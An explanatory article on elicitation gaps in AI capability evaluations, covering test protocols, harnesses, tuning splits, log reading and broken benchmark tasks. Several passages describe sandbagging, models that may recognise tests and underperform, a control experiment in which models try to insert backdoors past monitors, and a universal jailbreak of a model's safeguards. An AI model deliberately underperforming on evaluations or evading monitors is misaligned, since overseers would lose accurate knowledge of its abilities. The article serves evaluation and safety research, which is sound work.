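# Elicitation gaps in AI capability evaluations: why test scores can understate what models can do

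## What an elicitation gap is and why a test score is a lower bound

An AI capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, often before a model's release, and use the scores to judge how dangerous the model could be and which safeguards it needs. A score depends on the model but also on how it was tested. The same model may do better with clearer instructions, better software, more time or further training. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a trained model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score the same model could have reached with a stated amount of effort.

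### One task and its protocol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, asked language models to build a simple web service to a written specification (*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, 2024). The task was harmless and came from a collection of 195.

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It can write the code for a web service but cannot run it unaided, so testers connect the model to software called a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), which works in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, the text that describes the task and the available tools. The model replies with, for example, a command to create a file. The harness runs the command on a computer set aside for the test, adds the output to the record of the exchange so far, and sends the longer record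 back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the work is finished or uses up its token budget, the most text it may read and write in one attempt.

Then a person or a program has to decide whether the web service works. Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks, uses the usual format. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as consisting of an instruction, a container (a self-contained computing environment where the model works), a suite of automatic checks and a reference solution.

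The protocol is everything the testers fix for a run: tasks, prompts, harness, model settings, token budget, number of attempts and scoring. METR's simplest harness let the model run only command-line instructions and Python code, while a later one added file editing, web browsing and image input. Testers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance on examples of similar tasks done well.

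A test score is hard to interpret without its protocol, yet scores are often published without one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. They argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how they were elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which users can often switch on or off, that makes them write out long working before they answer. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed which setting the researchers had used.

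### The gap as a formula

Let S(P) be the model's score under the protocol P that the testers used, averaged over enough repeats that luck plays no part. Let C(B) be the best score that any protocol costing at most B could reach with the same model on the same tasks. Then

$$\text{elicitation gap} = C(B) - S(P)$$

B stands for effort, which here includes staff time, computation, money, and access, such as permission to fine-tune the model. If P required no more than B, the gap cannot be negative, because C(B) is the best score among all the protocols that B allows, including P. A larger B allows more protocols and rules none out, so C(B) either rises or stays the same.

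The gap is defined only for a stated budget B. If a hypothetical model solves 30% of a set of tasks, an afternoon spent rewording the prompt might raise its score to 33%, and a month of work with fine-tuning might raise it to 50%. The gap is then 3 percentage points for the first budget and 20 for the second, and both figures are equally correct. Assuming unlimited effort doesn't help, because with enough computation and data a team could keep training the model until it had in effect built a new one, and C(B) would no longer describe the model being tested.

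So B has to come from the purpose of the test, and for safety testing that usually means asking who might get hold of the model and what they could do with it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this link explicit. It notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and assess the answers, and in their access to computing power. A lone amateur and a state laboratory would therefore have different values of B, and the gap for the same measured score would be different for each.

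In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims to measure what a model could do after "plausible amounts" of further work, and gives reasons for not testing the model as it stands. Someone may steal the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and fine-tune it. Even if nobody can, a widely deployed model will meet many users who try many different prompts and tools. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has tweaked the model to fail the test tasks while it keeps the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such gaming harder. On *Resources*, a page that collects its evaluation materials, METR writes that a small, experienced team should hopefully manage the elicitation work within a month, which is about as concrete as published statements of B get in this early work.

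The formula also assumes that a human does the eliciting. That suits misuse, where evaluators need only consider what people can get out of the model, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. But an AI system acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out, and no estimate of an attacker's budget covers that case.

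Testers never observe C(B) directly. They see only the scores from the protocols they tried, and the best of those scores is a lower bound on C(B). Any measured elicitation gap is therefore likely to be smaller than the true gap.

### Why one success proves more than many failures

If the model builds the web service and it works, the testers know that the model can do this task, and no later failure will change that. If the model fails, they know only that one protocol did not produce a working service. To show that the model *cannot* build one, they would have to rule out every other protocol within the budget, most of which nobody has tried. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

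A success is evidence of a capability only if it is genuine. The model may instead have guessed the answer, repeated a solution from its training data, or benefited from a faulty scoring program. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do what it did in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but real situations are not drawn from it. One success in many attempts also doesn't show that the model can succeed reliably.

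A model may fail a task for many reasons besides a lack of ability, so a single failed item is, in the words of *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The testers may not have tried hard enough to find a protocol that suits the model. The prompt may be unclear, a bug in the harness may cut off part of the instructions, or a necessary tool may be missing. The token budget may be too small, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a low score may then reflect the evaluation setup. The model may refuse on ethical grounds or wrongly reply that a language model cannot use the internet; METR's guidelines list both. The task may be broken, with an ambiguous instruction, a missing file or a scorer that rejects correct work. The model may also underperform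 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Testers can address most of these causes with more effort, but sandbagging is harder. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes it as well known that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and argues mathematically that this limit would remain even after thorough elicitation. Suppose a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator perceives them. The model can then answer as a weaker model would, and the evaluator cannot detect this from the answers. On this argument, behaviour alone can show that an ability is absent only if the model cooperates. The proof is highly idealised, since it assumes the model can produce any reply that its perceptions allow. It also covers only the ability to distinguish inputs, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. It does show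 that testers who rely on behaviour always assume something about the model's cooperation.

A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but its strength depends on how reliably the test brings that ability out. Suppose a test brings out an ability in 95% of the models that have it. Models with the ability then fail one time in 20, and models without it always fail, so a failure divides the odds that a model has the ability by 20. If the test brings out the ability in only 10% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the odds by only a tenth. Testers seldom know which of these tests they have run. This point is central to Barnett and Thiergart's argument. They say testers have no principled way to determine whether they have elicited a capability as well as possible, so a failure is not strong evidence of absence on its own. They also argue that being more thorough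 cannot solve this problem within current methods. METR is more hopeful. In its guidelines, it recommends that testers fix the failures that look easy to fix and treat the rest as informative, although it described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them.

The disagreement matters most when someone uses a low score to call a model safe. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that such arguments often assume that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with that capability. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model scores T on a test of hacking skill. The model scores S(P), which is below T, so the developer goes ahead with ordinary safeguards. But the danger depends on C(B) for the attackers the developer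 has in mind. The decision is sound only if the elicitation gap is smaller than the distance from S(P) to T, and the developer cannot tell whether it is from the score alone.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example shows how wrong such a decision could be. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the cases involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of the cases in one attempt and 100% with several attempts. With any threshold between 5% and 71%, the verdict on the model would have depended on which team ran the test. This is one benchmark and an unusually large jump, but a developer who had only the first result could not have predicted the second.

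*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that a model's provider should report its capability results as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the provider did and did not test. This would still not show how far the model's actual capability may exceed the reported score.

### Early attempts to measure the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected results on what they call post-training enhancements: techniques that improve a model after its initial, very expensive training. They sorted these into tools, prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The gains came from different benchmarks in different units, so the team converted them into a common currency, the compute-equivalent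 gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that an unenhanced model would need in order to match the enhanced one.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much, on that benchmark, as five times more training computation would have done.

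Davidson and colleagues' clearest example is a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems by Cobbe and colleagues. A language model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem. A second model, the verifier, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution was correct, rated all 100, and the highest-rated one became the answer. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that had only been fine-tuned on correct answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train. Because the smaller model did better, the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training computation, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

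Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This is a concern for anyone who has to choose a value of B, because people who could never afford to train such a model could still greatly improve its performance on particular tasks. Davidson and colleagues conclude that testers should use the best available enhancements and treat the measured capability as a lower bound. They also recommend adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a level of capability below the one considered dangerous.

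The individual figures are uncertain, as the survey acknowledges. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that favored their own techniques. A high ratio can also mean that extra training computation does little for that benchmark, not that the enhancement does a lot. And the measure doesn't work for many agent tasks, because a bare language model of any size cannot run code or browse the web.

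METR's 2024 study measured plain success rates on agent tasks. The 195 tasks fell into 12 families, including coding, repairing servers, simple cybersecurity and difficult question answering, and METR used none of them to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and success rates had stopped rising by that limit.

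METR measured the effect of OpenAI's post-training separately from the effect of better harnesses. It first kept its simplest harness fixed and changed the version of GPT-4 inside it, from the raw model to the initial release to the June 2023 update. It then kept the June 2023 model fixed and tried three better harnesses. The most elaborate harness generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. A reward model is trained to predict human ratings, and METR's was trained on 8,947 of them.

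| Model and harness | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, simplest harness | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simplest harness | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate harness | 38 ± 6% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points (the rounded figures in the table give 25), about as much as METR's best harness gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own improvements added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively takes this as evidence that dramatic improvements are not easy to find once OpenAI has trained the model to follow instructions and use tools. Testers who had only the raw model and METR's first attempt at prompting it would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do on these tasks.

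In these figures, post-training made about as much difference as moving from one model generation to the next, and the better harnesses made much less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than a change of model version, but these figures don't support that claim.

METR says its estimates could be wrong in either direction. They could be too high because METR picked tasks at a difficulty where these agents were likely to differ, which inflates the differences, and spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. They could be too low because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights, and left several obvious techniques untried. The tasks were also mostly ordinary ones, of the kind OpenAI had probably already trained for, and dangerous tasks may have more room for easy gains.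 METR expected "substantial headroom to remain", so the 8 points are best read as what one team found with one set of techniques on a model from 2023.

In the same study, METR also ran GPT-4 in two off-the-shelf, open-source harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, after adapting both to its own system. GPT-4 did noticeably worse in both than in METR's simplest harness.

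## Choosing the claim to test and designing the experiment

Testers should decide what claim they want to support before choosing a protocol, because the right protocol depends on the claim. Testers who want to know which of two models is better can reasonably run both in the same mediocre harness, even if the models do badly in it, but those who want to know the most a model can do need the best harness they can find or build.

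### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims and recommends a different setup for each. A capability claim is that a model can complete tasks of a certain type when testers try to get its best performance. To test it, they should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. A comparative claim is that one model outperforms another under shared conditions. Testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. A safeguard claim is that the protections around a model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, hold up against a particular kind of attacker. Testers should mount the strongest attack that attacker could credibly manage.

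OpenAI cites METR's work on time horizons as an example of a good comparison. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method for every model in a batch, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it expanded its task set and switched evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that a difference between two time horizons comes from the models rather than the measurement.

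The same design can mislead anyone who wants a ceiling. With S for the measured score, C for the best attainable score and G for the gap between them, the true difference between models 1 and 2 is

$$C_1 - C_2 = (S_1 - S_2) + (G_1 - G_2)$$

The comparison measures only S₁ − S₂. If the shared harness suits model 1 much better than model 2, the difference between the gaps may be larger than the difference between the scores. Suppose model 1 scores 45% and model 2 scores 40% in the shared harness, while the best harness for each would give 50% and 65%. The comparison is accurate, since model 1 does better in the shared harness. But a developer who used these scores with a danger threshold of 60% would judge both models safe, even though model 2 can reach 65%.

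On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction. Compaction replaces older parts of a long working record with a summary so that the model can continue. Even if every model were tested in the same harness, leaving out compaction would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

OpenAI acknowledges that a capability claim would ideally be tested with a harness built for each task and model, but that this is impractical for now. At a minimum, it asks outside evaluators to run its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and not only through a stripped-down interface. This is sensible advice for finding the most an OpenAI model can do. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents in general, but it has an interest in the outcome. Codex may suit other companies' models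 less well, and the comparison would then favor OpenAI's.

Even when testers give each model its own harness, they should score all the answers in the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes nine countries and the European Union, separates scoring from the generation of answers and calls for scoring to always be the same for every model. Whether to fix the prompts and settings as well depends on the goal, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

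To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators need to put their elicitation effort into the attack. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that produced prohibited cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and preserved it over many turns. If they had tried only simple prompts, they could have claimed only that the model resists simple prompts. But OpenAI warns that testers who use far more resources than any real attacker could will exaggerate the problem.

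Test results for one claim seldom apply to another. For example, a refusal in a safeguard test is evidence that the safeguard works, but a refusal in a capability test doesn't show what the model could have done.

### From a feared outcome to a test

Developers usually care about a capability claim because they fear a particular harm, and a test score is several steps away from that harm. Joshua Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, describes four steps, with an experiment on sabotaged software as the example:

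1. Specify a risk metric, which is a measure of the harm itself. In the experiment it was based on the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model would insert into its developer's code.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the harmful task or contains easier parts of it. The researchers wrote software engineering problems in which models tried to insert backdoors despite monitoring.
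3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task. A red team, meaning people who play the part of the attacker, prompted the models to carry out promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the risk metric. The researchers used statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of how many backdoors the models might insert in actual use.

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the risk metric. This is demanding because the score from the third step is only a lower bound on what the model can do. To treat it as an upper bound, testers must assume that the proxy task is no harder than the real one, that their elicitation is at least as good as any the model will get in use, and that their extrapolation is conservative. If the proxy task is harder than real sabotage, the final number will be too low, however careful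 the statistics are.

The third step also takes two forms. Human-bounding elicitation, as Redwood Research calls it, sets an upper bound on what people could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a harness around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do by itself, in case something in real use triggers dangerous behavior that the test did not. In both cases, testers use a substitute at least as dangerous as the real threat. They use a red team in place of human attackers, and in place of the model they use a deliberately pessimistic version, built to behave as badly as the real one might.

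If a skilled red team can't get a model to insert a backdoor that the monitors miss, that is decent evidence that less skilled attackers would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that the model would fail when acting alone, because the model may have strategies that no person would think to suggest. As an example of models working differently from people, Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which AI agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model may perform worse when testers make it imitate a human approach than when it uses its own. It could also recognise the test and underperform.

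### Whose effort the test has to match

For human attackers, the assessment depends on whether the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. The red team could not match the whole open-source community, but both it and the terrorists can read the methods that community publishes, so the red team should remain more capable than the terrorists.

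Testers can translate the differences between attackers that AISI lists fairly directly into a protocol. An attacker who knows the subject can notice when the model has gone wrong and steer it back, so testers who worry about such attackers need an expert on the team. A well-funded attacker can pay for long runs and many attempts, so a test with a small token budget is weak evidence about what that attacker could achieve.

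Attackers who can wait will benefit from elicitation methods published after the test. Redwood Research recommends repeating the elicitation as methods improve. This works as long as the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers, because it can then add safeguards or withdraw the model if a later test reveals more dangerous capabilities.

The developer loses that option once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them. Attackers can then fine-tune the model for as long as they like, and the developer cannot take it back. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could produce a substitute for "the entirety of the ML research community".

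However skilled they are, testers cannot imitate attackers who have more access than they do. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI therefore asks developers for a helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune.

However, the strongest possible elicitation isn't right for every claim. A test that matches the resources of a state laboratory may greatly overstate what an amateur could do with the model, and a test with amateurs may understate what anyone else could do with it.

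Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a test of the second kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had four hours of training in using language models. Hong and colleagues then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

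This is weak evidence that the models are no help with dangerous biology. So few people succeeded in either group that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

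The participants may also have failed to get the best help the models could give. Although the models could analyse photographs, 40% of the people with access never uploaded one. In the DNA task the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. A trained biologist might spot such errors or ask a better question, but a novice may not know enough to do so. Hong and colleagues say that their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and that it may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. They also note that biology-specific systems with fewer errors have appeared since. Their result applies to untrained people using mid-2025 models in one laboratory, so a developer worried about trained virologists needs a different test.

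The trial had no group of experts, so it could not measure how much the user's skill matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) come closer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compares novices using language models with the models working alone. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy on the computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but the models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, novices with language models scored 25%, experts without them scored 33%, and a language model alone scored 49%. Judging the models by the novices' scores would have put their capability at about half of what a plain prompt could reach.

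One exception to this pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, so the figures are rough.

### Baseline and pilot

Once the testers know whose effort they need to match, they can design the experiment. AISI turned its elicitation practices into a checklist because existing methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Researchers who follow it establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They write up both the ideas that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

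The baseline is the score under a simple, reasonable protocol before any tuning. Testers measure every later gain against it, so they need to know how much it varies by chance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on using language models to check AI-written clinical notes, measured how well a model distinguishes good notes from flawed ones. An unchanged baseline scored anywhere from 0.531 to 0.649 in repeated runs on the same material. A new prompt that scored 0.08 higher than a single unlucky baseline run might therefore be no better than the baseline.

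A pilot is a small trial of the whole procedure, and it is useful largely for finding mundane faults. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with small runs to check that the software works and the logs record what they should, then doing larger ones before the full run. It also suggests comparing early results with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the company hosting the model is serving a degraded copy, such as one that accepts less text. A handful of items will reveal only gross faults. If a model normally solves 80% of the tasks, it will fail five out of five about once in 3,000 times, so five failures almost certainly mean that something is broken, but evaluators could conclude very little from three successes out of five.

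Testers also use pilots to decide how large the main experiment should be, but pilot results can be misleading. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. The actual rates were far lower, and they write that novices found the work considerably harder than both experts and pilot testing had suggested. They add that future studies may need larger pilots.

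### Tuning without spoiling the test

After the pilot, the testers change the protocol step by step and keep what helps. METR advises starting with some very basic elicitation. The Network wants a record of every change, the reason for it and its effect. It also insists that testers tune on different tasks from those they use for the final score, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

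- An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, which the testers use for manual experiments and for reading the model's answers closely.
- A tuning set of 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set of 20–30% of the items, which they do not look at during tuning and use only for the reported score.

Other sources call the evaluation set a held-out set. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network says in a footnote that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Suppose the model's true success rate is 40%. With 1,000 items, a 70/30 split leaves 300 for evaluation, and the standard error of the final score (its typical error due to which items happened to be selected) is about 2.8 percentage points. The testers could probably tune well enough on 200 items and keep 800 for evaluation, which would reduce the error to 1.7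 points.

Agent benchmarks are often much smaller. A quarter of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is 22, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. A measured score of 40% would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 60%. More attempts at the same 22 tasks would not solve this, because those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. The Network leaves agent evaluations outside the scope of its guidance, although it says that many of the same practices apply. With so few tasks, it may be better to tune on a different set of tasks and keep the whole benchmark for the final run, much as METR did in its 2024 study.

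Testers can also let the two sets overlap without noticing. Many benchmarks contain several variants of one original question, and a random split will put some variants on each side. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports this overlap in its own analysis of GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems whose templates, at three levels of difficulty, come from the same 100 questions. The researchers first split the templates separately at each level. Across 20 such splits, between 28 and 37 original questions appeared on both sides. They then split the problems by original question and recalculated all the results. The main result for a single attempt stayed the same to two decimal places, but some results for 16 attempts changed noticeably, though leakage may not explain the whole change. It is safer to keep all variants of a question on the same side. *Evaluation Cards*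 (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, includes an explanation of how evaluators separated the sets.

### Twenty equally good prompts

Overfitting means adapting a protocol to chance features of the tasks used to tune it, so that it scores better on those tasks than on others. It can happen even when every prompt is equally good.

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts and tries each on 25 tasks. Unknown to the team, the model has a 40% chance of success on each task with any of the prompts. An average prompt will solve 10 of the 25 tasks, but luck spreads the scores out, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

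$$0.40 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{25}} \approx 0.58$$

The best prompt will appear to score about 58%, and about half the time it will score 60% or more. If the team then runs this prompt on 100 new tasks, the expected score is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 points, because the prompt won only by luck. A larger tuning set also reduces the overestimate. With 100 tasks per prompt, the winner would appear to score about 49%, and with 400 tasks about 45%.

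The calculation treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of success on every task. But a model will solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never, whichever prompt it gets. If the team tries all 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, the scores will therefore be closer together than the calculation predicts, and the best one will be less inflated. Those 25 tasks may still be unusually easy as a group, and the team needs new tasks to detect that too.

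An inflated score can mislead a team testing for dangerous capabilities, even though it errs on the side of caution. The team would believe its tuning had improved performance by 18 points when it had made no difference, and might stop looking for methods that work. Inflated scores also make comparisons unfair. A developer that tried 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could report an 18-point lead even if the two models were equally good.

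Testers can legitimately make a claim similar to the inflated one, that an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked could try all 20 prompts on each task and would succeed far more than 40% of the time. To support it, they should measure the share of new tasks that at least one of the prompts solves, because the luckiest prompt's score doesn't measure this.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a search for better prompts for two tasks that involved checking clinical notes. The researchers accepted a new prompt when it did better on 20 consultations, and 15 candidates passed over 30 rounds. But a gain of five to seven points on those consultations could disappear on 47 held-out ones, where the final prompts changed the scores by −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Before discovering this, the researchers had written out the winning prompt from an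 earlier search for use, and it produced 21.9% false alarms on new data.

Before the later search began, the team measured the baseline on the held-out consultations. It could then run each final prompt on them once, at the end, with no chance to tune against the result. The team had also decided to adopt a new prompt only if it beat the baseline on the held-out data. None did, so it kept its existing prompts.

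## Sorting failures: broken tasks, refusals, cheating and real inability

Each run gives testers a pass or a fail, but not the reason for it. To separate real inability from broken tasks, refusals and cheating, they have to read the logs, which are step-by-step records of what the model received, wrote and did.

### Reading the logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions and tools the model starts with. The execution is the loop of messages, commands and results, including the model's reasoning where the developer discloses it. The outputs are the final answer and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader saw and why it made its decision, because the grader may be at fault. Gaps in a log can make it useless. For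 instance, a reader without the full instructions can't tell whether the model's unexpected route to an answer broke the rules.

A run can last thousands of steps and an evaluation can have hundreds of runs, so testers have to choose what to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some logs in full and only the start and end of others. It suggests starting with runs that stopped close to a limit, which may point to a fault in the tools or the task, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may have relied on shortcuts. It also suggests looking at any model that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

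Once testers know what they are looking for, they can search all the logs automatically. A text search will find fixed phrases, such as the error message "command not found". For behavior that models describe in many different ways, testers use another language model as a scanner to read and label each log. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or label a log as containing something that clearly isn't there. They advise testers to make the scanner cite the relevant lines and to compare its labels with human ones on a sample of logs. That sample should include logs the scanner did not flag, so that testers can find what it missed.

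### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines set out what to do with each failure. Testers begin with basic elicitation: they fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context window. If it is noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models, the testers need to do more elicitation.

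They then sort the remaining failures into three kinds. Spurious failures can change the score a lot but have little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly all tasks. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but it may do harm on other tasks.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
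| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the tuning set |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try a fix on the tuning set and count what remains as failures |

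Bugs are always spurious under this scheme. Bad habits in the model are harder to classify. METR's examples include "laziness", where the model does part of the work and suggests that somebody else finish it, and giving up with most of the token budget unused. To count as spurious, a habit should be something an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could remove the habit. If it overestimates some tasks and underestimates others, it probably lacks judgment, which METR would class as a real failure.

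The way testers count failed runs can change the score considerably. If 30 of 100 runs succeed, 15 fail for spurious reasons, 10 fail because of tradeoffs and 45 are real failures, the raw score is 30%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 45%, and adding the tradeoffs raises it to 55%. Recounting is quick, but it assumes that the model would have succeeded every time without the fault. A model that received only half its instructions might still have failed with the full set. Rerunning the task therefore gives better evidence. Counting spurious failures as successes is best kept for cases where testers want a cautious estimate of the most the model could do.

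METR lets testers stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and the five most important causes of failure, if fixing those only reveals new kinds of failure. Testers must read every run in the final test that fell short of the best score and write down why it did, so that an outsider can check how they sorted the failures. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

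METR had not tried the scheme in a full evaluation, nor had it confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to elicitation as it expected. There is some reason to doubt the boundary around real failures. One of METR's examples from 2024 is the difficulty of compressing a long record of work into the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. Compaction does this, and it later improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so at least part of this supposedly real limitation depended on the harness. METR allowed for this in its definition, noting that a failure may look real because the ideal tools are laborious to build. "Real" is therefore best read as "METR's testers saw no obvious fix at the time."

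### Broken tasks

Some tasks have faults that make every model fail. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that this was true of half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a model works as an airline's customer service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The benchmark compares the model's actions with an answer key.

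Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all models, and for tasks that more capable models failed relatively more often. Better models should rarely do worse, so a reversal suggests that the answer key is wrong. Two language models then read the logs and judged whether each failed run should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the model to cancel a booking when the policy prohibited it. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

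The benchmark's usual measure is pass^5, the probability that a model succeeds in all five attempts at a task. It is much stricter than pass@5, which requires only one success. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up about half the benchmark.

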